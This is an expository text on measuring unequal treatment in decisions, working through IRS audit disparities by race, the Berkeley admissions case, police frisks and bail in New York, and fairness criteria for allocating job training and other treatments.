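### Race and tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first names, surnames and small census areas. The probability averaged 12.2%, matching the census figure. They then estimated how often the IRS audits Black and non-Black taxpayers, using about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

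They then estimated the gap in two ways, expecting one to be too low and the other too high. The first was weighting. The second was a regression of audits on the probability of being Black, whose slope gives the predicted difference in audit rates between someone who is certainly Black and someone who certainly isn't. Let Δ be the true gap, which for an audit is the Black rate minus the non-Black rate, or −C. Let D show whether the IRS audited a return, S whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the inferred probability. In large samples the two estimates approach

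Δ − E[Cov(D, S | b)] / Var(S) for weighting, and

Δ + E[Cov(D, b | S)] / Var(b) for the regression.

If both average covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The first is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same inferred probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with names and addresses more typical of Black taxpayers are audited more often. To check whether both are positive, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. Both were, and results were similar in six other states.

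Weighting gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points, with audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Sampling error is small because there are so many returns, and the 95% interval for the weighted estimate is 0.81 to 0.82 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the missing labels. The range also depends on the assumption about the covariances. An earlier method without that assumption gave bounds too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

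The gap was largest, between 1.95 and 2.89 points, among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Among everyone else, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the true gap could be above 0.18 because the North Carolina data did not establish that the regression overstates it for this group.

All these figures describe recorded decisions. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, though race is not one of the inputs. To see what known rules would do, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns, which show how much tax people actually underreported. They simulated different rules for selecting among the credit claimants in this sample, keeping the overall share selected at the IRS's 1.45%. They estimated the rates by weighting.

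| Returns selected by | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants | Signed disparity, C (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | −1.96 |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | −1.75 |
| Predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | +1.26 |
| Actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | +0.89 |

The rule that looks for overclaimed credits comes close to IRS practice, and government documents describe the main programme for auditing these taxpayers as aimed at finding such claims. Looking for underreported tax of any kind reverses the gap. The claimants who underreport most tend to have hidden business income, and they are disproportionately non-Black. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim lead to overclaimed credits and are more common on Black taxpayers' returns.

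## Why unequal treatment rates may not be unfair

A gap in treatment rates can arise because the groups have different covariates, as in the simulated tax audits, or because an authority treats people with identical records differently. An analyst who finds a gap will usually want to know how much each cause contributes.

### Splitting the gap in two

Let P(x|s) be the share of group s that has covariates x. The signed predictive disparity is then the sum of two parts:

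C(π) = Σ π(x, 0)[P(x|0) − P(x|1)] + Σ P(x|1)[π(x, 0) − π(x, 1)].

Both sums run over every value of x. The first, the "covariate part", is the gap that would remain if the rule treated everyone as it now treats group 0. It reflects only the groups' different covariates. The second, the "rule part", compares each group 1 member's chance of treatment with that of a group 0 member who has the same covariates, and averages the differences over group 1. Labour economists split wage gaps in much the same way, using what they call an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

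Suppose an employment office gives applicants with work experience an 80% chance of a training place and everyone else a 30% chance, whatever their sex. Half the men have experience, compared with 30% of the women. The treatment rates are 55% for men and 45% for women, and the covariate part is

0.8 × (0.5 − 0.3) + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

If a rule ignores the sensitive attribute, π(x, 0) and π(x, 1) are the same, so the rule part of the gap is zero. The whole gap then comes from differences in the distribution of x between the groups.

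If the office gave experienced women a 70% chance instead of 80%, the women's rate would fall to 42% and the gap would grow to 13 points. The covariate part would still be 10 points, and the rule part would be 3, because the 30% of women who are experienced would each have a chance 10 points lower.

A second, equally valid way to do the split uses the women's chances in the first sum and the men's covariates in the second. This gives 8 points for the covariate part and 5 for the rule part. The rule part is larger than in the first version because the unequal treatment affects experienced people, and more of the men are experienced. An analyst who wants to know what women lose through unequal treatment should use the first version, because it averages over the covariates that women have.

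The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the office slightly favoured women, giving them an 82% chance with experience and 32% without, their overall rate would be 47%, still 8 points below the men's. The covariate part would be +10 points and the rule part −2. Women would do better than men at each level of experience but worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined group.

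### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). With so many applicants, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of nearly 10 percentage points.

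Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the figures in 1975. Of the 85 departments they compared, only four showed a significant bias against women, while six did against men. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the data for the six largest departments, which received more than a third of all applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
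|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men's advantage in the other two was small. But 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected about two-thirds or more of their applicants.

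With department as the covariate, the covariate part makes up almost all of the gap of about 14 points (before rounding). The rule part is close to zero if the analyst weights departments by where women applied. Weighting them by where men applied changes the rule part to about −7 points, in women's favour, and raises the covariate part to 21. Department A accounts for most of the change, because its 20-point advantage for women gets a weight of 6% in the first calculation and 31% in the second. Weighting departments by the applications of both sexes together gives a result in between, with admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

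None of these calculations suggests that the six departments, taken together, favoured men over women who applied to the same department. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination, and attributed the overall gap to social pressures that steer men and women towards different subjects.

That conclusion clears the committees, but it doesn't show that the university was fair to women in every respect. If the university had chosen to offer few places in the subjects women preferred, an analysis within departments would not reveal it.

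### A missing variable at Berkeley

The statistician William Kruskal raised a different objection at the time. Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if some other factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence.

For example, suppose a department admits 60% of men from within the state and 30% of men from elsewhere, while the rates for women are 50% and 20%. Of its 300 male applicants, 100 live in the state, and of its 300 female applicants, 200 do. The department therefore admits 60 + 60 = 120 men and 100 + 20 = 120 women, or 40% of each. The overall rates are equal even though a woman's chance of admission is 10 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place.

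Bhadane and colleagues ask what the Berkeley data can show if such hidden factors may exist. If sex affected admission only through the choice of department, the sum of two shares could not exceed one for any department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and got in, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second is calculated the same way for those who applied there and did not get in. The data for all six departments easily satisfy this inequality, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the data leave the question of fairness "undecidable".

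They are right not to treat the pass as evidence of fairness, because these departments could not have failed. Department C drew 12% of the men and 32% of the women, the largest combined share of any department. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44. The inequality allows for hidden factors of any strength, so it can detect discrimination only when a very large share of applicants choose the same department. An investigator would need applicants' files to learn more about Berkeley.

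### How adjustment can excuse too much

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe two opposite mistakes in studies of discrimination. One, omitted-variable bias, arises when the analyst fails to control for a factor that is relevant to the decision and differs between the groups. It can hide discrimination, as in the residence example, or make fair decisions look discriminatory. If a lender considers applicants' payment histories and the analyst has no record of them, a racial difference in those histories will look like unequal treatment.

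Included-variable bias arises when the analyst controls for something that does not justify the decision. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though the lenders discriminated through their choice of neighbourhoods.

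A covariate can stand in for the sensitive attribute even if nobody intends it to. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulate hiring data in which women have less work experience than men and hair length is irrelevant to the job. They train a model to bring the hiring rates close together without using the applicants' sex as an input, and the resulting model favours applicants with long hair. It treats a man and a woman with the same experience and hair length alike, so its rule part is zero, even though it uses hair length only as a sign of sex.

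In the extreme case where the covariates completely reveal group membership, Lipton and colleagues point out that anyone could rewrite a rule that uses sex as one that officially doesn't. No woman would have the same covariates as any man, so there would be nobody to compare her with, and the rule part would be undefined. Adding covariates doesn't always bring an analyst closer to a fair comparison.

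A covariate relevant to the decision raises a harder problem if earlier discrimination has shaped it. Suppose 45% of the women in the training example would have had work experience if employers had not turned some of them away. The same rule would then have treated 52.5% of women, so 7.5 of the 10 points would be due to the employers. The office may reply that it didn't cause the difference and that experienced people make better use of the course, while its critics may say that it is adding a second disadvantage to the first. The split can't settle this disagreement, because it puts all 10 points in the covariate part either way. The 45% would also be hard to establish, since it depends on what would have happened to these women without the discrimination.

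*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) separates disparities that arise from legitimate qualifications from those that arise from practices such as redlining. This division is more useful than the one between the covariate part and the rule part, but it requires a judgement about each covariate. The paper describes Berkeley as a case of confounding rather than actual discrimination, which makes that judgement look easier than it is. A confounder would have to influence both an applicant's sex and the decision, but choice of department comes after sex and may depend on it. Controlling for department therefore removes one way sex could affect admission, and that needs a justification.

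### What counts as a justification in American law

American law on disparate impact gives one answer to which covariates justify a gap. It began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for promotion, and far fewer of its Black employees had one. The requirement was the same for everyone, so the rule part of the gap was zero. The Court still found it unlawful, regardless of the company's motives, because a diploma had little to do with how well people did the job.

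The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Jung and colleagues quote, uses the case to explain included-variable bias. An analyst who controlled for diplomas would probably have found a smaller racial gap in hiring, but this finding would not have helped the company's defence, because the diploma requirement was the practice in dispute.

Under this doctrine, once the person bringing the case shows that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer must justify the practice by showing that it relates to job performance. Even a justified practice can be unlawful if another would serve the same purpose with less disparity, as the Court said in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* in 1975. The four-fifths rule gave agencies a rough way to decide which gaps were large enough to need a justification. The separate doctrine of disparate treatment concerns intentional discrimination,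 which statistics alone are rarely enough to prove.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 rejects the kind of liability that *Griggs* had allowed. The office advises the executive branch, so its opinion affects which cases agencies bring and what guidance they issue. It can't overrule the Supreme Court or repeal the 1991 law that added disparate impact to the employment statute. Jung and colleagues also mention that Illinois and California have passed broader versions of the doctrine.

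An office can follow the same steps even if the law doesn't require it to. It can treat a gap in training places as a reason to check whether experience predicts who benefits from the course, and whether a shorter experience requirement would work as well.

### Differences and disparities in health care

A similar distinction exists in medicine. The Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, which Congress requested to assess disparities in the care that racial and ethnic minorities received, used the word "disparity" for only part of the overall difference in care. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* summarises the report's definition as a difference in the quality of care that is not due to patients' health status or clinical needs. The definition also excludes differences due to patients' preferences.

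Suppose 60% of white heart patients and 45% of Black heart patients have an operation, a difference of 15 percentage points. If 5 of those points arise because fewer of the Black patients have the kind of disease the operation treats, and 2 because more of them decline it, the disparity is the remaining 8 points.

Under the definition, an analyst controls for little besides need and preference, which helps to prevent included-variable bias. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes work in which Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the outcomes of Black and white patients after emergency surgery. Adjusting for the hospital as well as for patients' characteristics made the estimated disparity much smaller, which suggests that much of it arises from differences between hospitals. But the hospital where a patient is treated isn't a clinical need, so this result is no reason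 to subtract that portion from the disparity.

Differences in access to care are harder to classify. The 2003 report set aside differences due to access, such as insurance, because the committee wanted to study what happened once patients reached a doctor. The version quoted in *Race/Ethnicity, insurance, income and access to care* also counts unjustified differences in access as disparities. If insurance explained 3 of the remaining 8 points in the example, the disparity would be 5 points under the first version and 8 under the second. A doctor might reasonably prefer the first version and a health minister the second, since only the minister can do much about insurance.

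Preferences raise the same problem as work experience. Patients may decline an operation because doctors treated them or their relatives badly in the past, and the definition would still exclude those refusals from the disparity.

### Police frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues offer a way to control only for what justifies a decision. Their data cover 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer may pat down, or frisk, a person they suspect of carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black people (57 to 43) as for white people (44 to 56).

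Jung and colleagues first use the frisks to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, based on everything the officers recorded. They then compare the frisk rates of people with the same estimated chance. This replaces the long list of covariates with one, the risk the law allows officers to act on. A covariate affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts weapons.

| What the analysis controls for | Odds of a frisk compared with white people |
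|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

Controlling for every recorded factor removes most of the gap. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races than for others but which predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk alone makes the gap larger than it is with no controls, because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

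To check that the method could detect such a gap, Jung and colleagues simulated officers who ignored race but responded to the other recorded features much as the real officers had. The analysis with all the controls correctly showed that race had no direct effect. Yet the odds of a frisk for Black people were 1.6 times those for white people with the same risk. In the two-part split, the rule part was zero and the covariate part contained a large gap that risk could not justify.

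The method has its own omitted-variable problem, since an officer may notice something suspicious and not record it. Jung and colleagues therefore recalculated their results assuming that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people were still more likely to be frisked than white people at the same risk. The results also depend on risk being the only good reason for a frisk. If police may legitimately set different policies for different places, the analyst should also control for location, which lowers the ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 but leaves the ratio for Black people at about 2.0.

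A single ratio can also hide a disparity that reverses between risk levels. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but they frisked high-risk Black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. Which group fared worse overall depends on how much weight the analyst gives each risk level.

### Bail decisions in New York

Judges who set bail face a similar choice. They are meant to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct (failing to appear in court or committing a new crime). *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Comparing defendants who came before the same court in the same period reduces the gap to 6.8 points.

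Arnold and colleagues want to compare white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, but nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved. They therefore use the rota that assigns judges to court sessions, which makes it largely a matter of chance whether a defendant faces a lenient or a strict judge. If a judge released everyone, researchers could measure the average misconduct rate for each race from that judge's cases. No judge does, but some come close, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from the most lenient judges to a release rate of 100%. They estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

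These averages are enough to calculate the release rates. Of all white defendants, 20.4% were released and then committed misconduct, while 34.6% would have committed misconduct if released. Judges therefore released 0.204/0.346, or 59%, of the white defendants who would have committed misconduct. The same calculation gives the other release rates.

| | White | Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
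| Release rate, all defendants | 76.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Release rate, those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Release rate, those who would not | 86% | 82% | 3.8 |

Judges released white defendants more often in both categories. The two gaps average 4.7 points when weighted by category size. The rest of the overall 7.2-point gap arises because a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants fall into the category with the lower release rate.

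With the adjustment for court and time, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, to judges treating defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently. The remaining 2.6 points come from the difference in misconduct risk. Given judges' legal duties, one can call the first portion unwarranted and the second warranted. The 4.2-point figure is their most cautious estimate of the unwarranted portion, and two other ways of extrapolating give 5.4 points. The unwarranted portion would be zero if the misconduct rate among Black defendants were 51.6% instead of 43.6%.

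Also controlling for criminal history and type of charge would have reduced the unwarranted portion from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Arnold and colleagues regard this as included-variable bias, because they already compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Among these defendants, any further effect of a criminal record is one way an unwarranted gap can arise.

Their standard is more demanding than the one Jung and colleagues apply to frisks, because it depends on what defendants would actually do, not on what anyone could predict. A judge might accurately sort defendants into a low-risk category, where 20% would commit misconduct, and a high-risk category, where 60% would, and release only the low-risk defendants. This judge treats people with the same predicted risk identically. But if 70% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants are low-risk, the judge releases 82% of the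 white defendants who would not commit misconduct and 67% of the Black defendants who would not, because a larger share of those Black defendants are in the high-risk category.

This judge has done nothing wrong by the standard of predicted risk, but by the standard of actual behaviour, the judge's seemingly innocent predictions have harmed Black defendants more. Arnold and colleagues use the second standard because they want to measure unequal effects whatever their source, and they find evidence of both racial bias and accurate but unequal predictions. They add that such a gap would probably be necessary to win a disparate-impact case but might not be sufficient. A court could also ask whether the judge had a better way of deciding, and the imaginary judge might not have had one.

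The 2.6 points are warranted only as far as the judges' decisions are concerned. Misconduct includes a new arrest, and the police may arrest Black defendants more readily than white defendants who behave in the same way. Arnold and colleagues say that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, or discrimination in housing and jobs, could account for some of the difference in risk, but a study of bail decisions takes those conditions as given.

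## Why equal treatment rates may not be fair

An employment office can give men and women places at the same rate and still put women at a disadvantage. Signed predictive disparity, C(π), depends only on each group's average chance of a place, not on who within the group gets the places or how much they gain.

### Equal rates from unequal chances

Suppose half the men and 80% of the women who apply for training have work experience, and the office treats them as follows.

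| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place, with experience | 80% | 65% |
| Chance of a place, without experience | 30% | 15% |
| Treatment rate | 55% | 55% |

A woman's chance is 15 points lower than that of a man with the same experience. C is still zero because the women have more experience, which offsets this gap (the covariate part is −15 points and the rule part is +15).

An office could arrive at this rule by trying to be fair. If it gave women the same chances as equally experienced men, it would treat 70% of them, and a manager who wanted equal rates could remove the gap by lowering every woman's chance by 15 points. A rule that ignores sex can't produce equal rates if it favors experienced people at all. If it gives experienced people a chance of a and everyone else a chance of b, then C = −0.3(a − b), which is zero only when a and b are equal.

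Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argue in *Fairness Through Awareness* that statistical parity is an inadequate definition of fairness, and propose that a rule should treat similar people similarly. A regulator, for example, would set a distance between 0 and 1 for every pair of people, based on how much they differ for the purpose at hand. The pair's chances of treatment could then differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants with the same experience are at distance zero, they must have equal chances, and the rule in the table fails this requirement.

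Treating similar people similarly doesn't guarantee parity either. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in treatment rates this rule allows is the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the least movement needed to turn one group's mix of characteristics into the other's, counting both how many people move and how far. Suppose the distance between having experience and not having it is 0.5. If 30% of the men would have to change categories to match the women's mix, the largest gap is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. The office would have this gap if it gave women the same chances as men with the same experience.

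When the groups differ this much, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping parity and requiring similar treatment only within each group, which they call "fair affirmative action". The rule in the table meets both requirements, so the two requirements can work against a disadvantaged group whose members are better qualified on average. Someone must also be able to justify the distances, which Dwork and colleagues count among the approach's hardest problems.

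### Poor selection within a group

Now suppose that, among both men and women, the course would raise half the applicants' chances of a job by 40 percentage points and do nothing for the rest. The office treats exactly the men who would gain, but chooses half the women by lottery. Both treatment rates are 50%, but the average gain is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for men and only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 for women, because half the women's places go to women whom the course doesn't help.

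The welfare disparity,

D(π) = W₀(π) − W₁(π),

is therefore 0.1, or 10 percentage points, although C is zero. Like C, it has an absolute form, |D(π)|.

An office could make this mistake by using an aptitude test that identifies the men who would gain but gives no information about which women would. Dwork and colleagues describe a worse case. In one group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group the reverse is true. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for talent among people in finance will choose the wrong members of the first group, even if the employer hires from both groups at the same rate. If the training office's test were wrong about women in the same way, the only women it treated would be those who gain nothing. D would rise to 0.2 and C would still be zero.

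Poor selection can also be deliberate. Dwork and colleagues point out that parity doesn't stop someone from choosing unqualified members of a group in order to justify discriminating against it later. They mention a milder version in hiring, where firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In the training example, the course's average effect would be 20 points for each sex if everyone took it. But the treated men gain 40 points on average and the treated women 20, so a manager might wrongly conclude that the course works half as well for women and cut their places.

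Estimating D, unlike C, requires data on outcomes and past treatment that was as good as random given X and S. Viviano and Bradic start by predicting each person's outcome with treatment, m₁, and without it, m₀. They then use the actual outcome, Y, to correct the predicted effect. If e is the person's chance of having received the treatment in the past, the estimated effect is

m₁ − m₀ + (Y − m₁)/e for someone who was treated, and

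m₁ − m₀ − (Y − m₀)/(1 − e) for someone who was not.

Multiplying each person's estimated effect by π and averaging within a group gives that group's welfare. Suppose a treated man's predicted chance of finding a job was 50% with treatment and 30% without it, his chance of being treated was one half, and he found a job. His estimated effect is 0.2 + (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.2. An individual's true effect can't exceed 1, but such errors average out over many people. The method is called "doubly robust" because the average is right in large samples if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are correct.

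A welfare disparity of zero doesn't prove that the office selects people well. The office could also reach zero by choosing the men by lottery too, which would halve the men's average gain and help no women.

### Unequal chances for people who would benefit

D can also be positive when the office treats everyone who would benefit. Suppose the course would get jobs for 20% of men and 10% of women and make no difference to anyone else. If the office treats exactly those people, the average gains are again 0.2 for men and 0.1 for women.

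Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, distinguish this case from poor selection by comparing treatment rates among "responders", the people who would have a good outcome with the treatment but not without it. When the office treats everyone the course would help, the rate is 100% for both sexes. In the lottery example, it is 100% for male responders and 50% for female responders, provided that the course harms nobody.

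If treatment harms no one, the measure is easy to estimate, because a group's responder rate is then its welfare under the rule divided by its average treatment effect, the average gain if everyone in the group took the course. In the lottery example, the responder rate is 0.2/0.2 = 1 for men and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for women.

Data can't confirm that a treatment never harms anyone, though. Suppose that, of the half of the men whom the office leaves out, 30% would find work if they all took the course and 30% would if none of them did. The course may make no difference to any of them. Or it may get jobs for 30% of them and keep another 30% from getting jobs they would otherwise have got, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent on applications. An experiment would produce the same figures in both cases, because it can't show what would happen to the same man both with and without the course.

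Responders could therefore make up anything from 0% to 30% of the men left out. Responders make up at least 40% of the men the office treats, since the course raises those men's employment by 40 points. The treatment rate among male responders is at least 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, and at most 100%. The rate among female responders is 50% whatever the course's effects, because the office chose the women by lottery. The gap between men and women is between 7 and 50 points. Kallus and Zhou narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how common harm is. If the course harms at most 5% of people with any given covariates, the men's rate is at least 0.4/0.45, or 89%, and the gap is at least 39 points.

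The range is wider if the office didn't use a lottery. Suppose it chose the women by some recorded but useless characteristic, such as the first letter of their surname, and 30% of women would find work without the course. With no limit on harm, the rate among female responders could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. The gap could then range from 71 points against women to 14 points in their favour.

This problem is harder than the one in the study of bail decisions in New York, because whether someone is a responder depends on two potential outcomes, and that study grouped defendants by only one.

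Kallus and Zhou tried their method on an experiment with about 7,950 French jobseekers, 3,385 of whom had been assigned to a public job-training programme. They simulated rules that gave places to the people with the highest estimated benefits. The programme raised employment by only 2.3 percentage points on average, so there may have been few people who would benefit (responders), and the ranges were wide. Responders' treatment rates differed little, if at all, by sex or nationality. But responders over 26 were up to 10 points less likely to get a place than younger responders.

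In a comparison of people whom the programme would not help, women may have been less likely than others to get a place. This gap could matter because training may be worth having even if it doesn't lead to a job. It also means that one group gets more of a scarce resource without advancing the programme's purpose.

### Equal treatment or equal results

Action fairness (equal treatment) and value fairness (equal results, also called outcome fairness) each have several definitions.

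*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines action fairness as giving people with the same covariates the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. In this section's first example, the office's original rule satisfies parity but not action fairness, because it gives women lower chances than men with the same experience. Giving women the men's chances would satisfy action fairness but violate parity. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2024) requires both action fairness and parity, so the rule must not use the sensitive attribute and treatment must be statistically independent of it.

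The case for action fairness is partly legal. Frauen and colleagues point to hiring and lending, where the law forbids discrimination in the decision itself. An authority also controls its own decisions but only partly controls what happens afterwards. It can correct an unequal rule before anyone starts the course, whereas outcomes may take years to appear.

The case for outcome fairness is that equal decisions can have unequal consequences. Bian and colleagues give the example of a training scheme that admits people equally, but some then drop out because they lack transport or have to care for relatives. An insurer might also charge two customers the same premium but be slower to pay one of them. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in Los Angeles, where a committee of the city's homelessness authority reported in 2018 that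 Black people seemed to receive housing at the same rate as white people. But they returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group.

The reason for unequal results also matters. Kallus and Zhou note that a training programme might help one group less because employers discriminate against its members. It might also help them less because its job-search advice doesn't suit the occupations in which they look for work. The first reason seems more troubling, but both could produce the same D.

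A decision-maker who wants equal results must choose between equal gains, as measured by D, and equal final outcomes. Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Pragmatic Fairness*. They propose reducing outcome disparities that are illegitimate, as when a company plans a recruitment campaign to correct an imbalance among its applicants. They recommend sharing the gains from a new policy equally when some existing differences are legitimate, or when the decision-maker can do little about them. One of their examples is an update to a health app that younger users will probably like more whatever the designers do.

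Gultchin and colleagues' version of equal gains is stricter than D = 0 because it requires the whole distribution of gains to match across groups. Two groups could both gain 10 points on average, even if everyone gains a little in one and a few people gain a lot in the other. As with responders, researchers can't observe the same person under both policies, so they can only bound the distribution, and even that requires assuming that outcomes are normally distributed.

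Another option is to make the worse-off group's average outcome as high as possible, which Frauen and colleagues call max-min fairness. Unlike a demand for equality, it never favours a rule that makes both groups worse off. But it makes no difference when there are no limits on the rule. For example, an office with unlimited places that may take sex into account can give everyone whichever option is better for them, which is best for both groups.

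Equal treatment and equal final outcomes often conflict. Suppose 40% of men and 30% of women would find work without a programme, and the course adds 20 points on average for each sex. If the office treats half of each by lottery, 50% of men and 40% of women find work, and the original gap remains. To close the gap by lottery, the office would need a treatment rate 50 points higher for women than for men. For example, treating 75% of women and 25% of men would bring both sexes to 45%.

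Jo and colleagues conclude that the two goals are compatible only in exceptional circumstances. However, their condition for compatibility multiplies each group's average treatment effect by the share of people treated. That calculation is correct for a lottery, but not if the office selects people by how much they would gain. Suppose, as before, that half of each sex would gain 40 points and the rest nothing. If the office treats exactly the women who would gain and a random half of the men, it treats 50% of each sex, and 50% of each find work. The condition would rule this out. This is far from ideal, though, because a man who would benefit is only half as likely to be treated as a woman who would.

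### When a rule can achieve both

Bian and colleagues use stricter definitions of fairness, which compare men and women with the same covariates. They work out when a rule can be "doubly fair", giving these men and women the same chance of treatment and the same expected outcome.

For people with covariates x, let g₀ be women's expected outcome minus men's if neither receives the treatment, and let g₁ be the same difference if both do. If everyone with these covariates has a chance p of treatment, the expected outcomes are equal when

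p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀ = 0, so that p = g₀/(g₀ − g₁).

This gives a probability between 0 and 1 only if g₀ and g₁ have opposite signs, or one of them is zero. For example, suppose women are 6 points less likely than men to have a job if neither takes the course, and 4 points more likely if both do. The office must then give both women and men a 60% chance of taking the course. If women are behind in both cases, no doubly fair rule exists. The condition on g₀ and g₁ must also hold for every value of x.

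Even when it does, p is fixed unless both differences are zero, so the office can't favour people who would gain more or offer fewer places when money is short. The rule may also treat men and women at different rates overall if their covariates differ.

Outcome fairness alone is easier to achieve, because the office can give men and women different chances of treatment. The office can achieve it whenever the ranges of outcomes it can produce for the two groups overlap. If the course raises men from 40% to 55% and women from 30% to 45%, the office can bring both to 40% by treating no men and two-thirds of the women. If the course instead raised women from 20% to only 35%, no rule would give equal outcomes.

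Since a doubly fair rule often doesn't exist, Bian and colleagues look for rules that can't become fairer in one respect without becoming less fair in the other. Among these, they choose the one that best serves the decision-maker's main goal. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between women and men with the same covariates, calculated separately for the chance of treatment and the expected outcome. In the offsetting example, treatment unfairness would be 0.15², or 0.0225, even though C is zero.

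They tested the method on the 335 finalists for the entrepreneurship programme, with a limit of 179 places.

| Rule chosen for | Expected to work in a startup | Treatment unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup work only | 23% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Double fairness | 22% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Equal treatment, by Viviano and Bradic's method | 15% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Equal outcomes, by Viviano and Bradic's method | 16% | 0.32 | 0.02 |

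Compared with the rule that considers only startup work, the double-fairness rule greatly reduces unequal treatment and halves the measure of unequal outcomes, while lowering the share of people working in startups by one percentage point. But an average squared difference of 0.06 still means a typical gap of about 24 points (the square root of 0.06) between the expected outcomes of women and men with the same covariates. The equal-treatment rule in the third row is fairer on both measures, but far fewer people would work in startups under it. Bian and colleagues allow some slack in the fairness requirements because they have to estimate unfairness from data, and this slack can lead to a less fair rule with better results.

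Their other test used 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records and a rule that classifies drivers as high or low risk. Their method reduced treatment unfairness from 0.33 to 0.03 and outcome unfairness from 1.14 to 0.18, while the insurer's average result worsened from −9.38 to −10.16. The records contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues simulated them with a formula that included a surcharge based on sex. Part of the outcome gap that their method reduced therefore came from this formula.

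## Deciding whether a counterfactual criterion can be used

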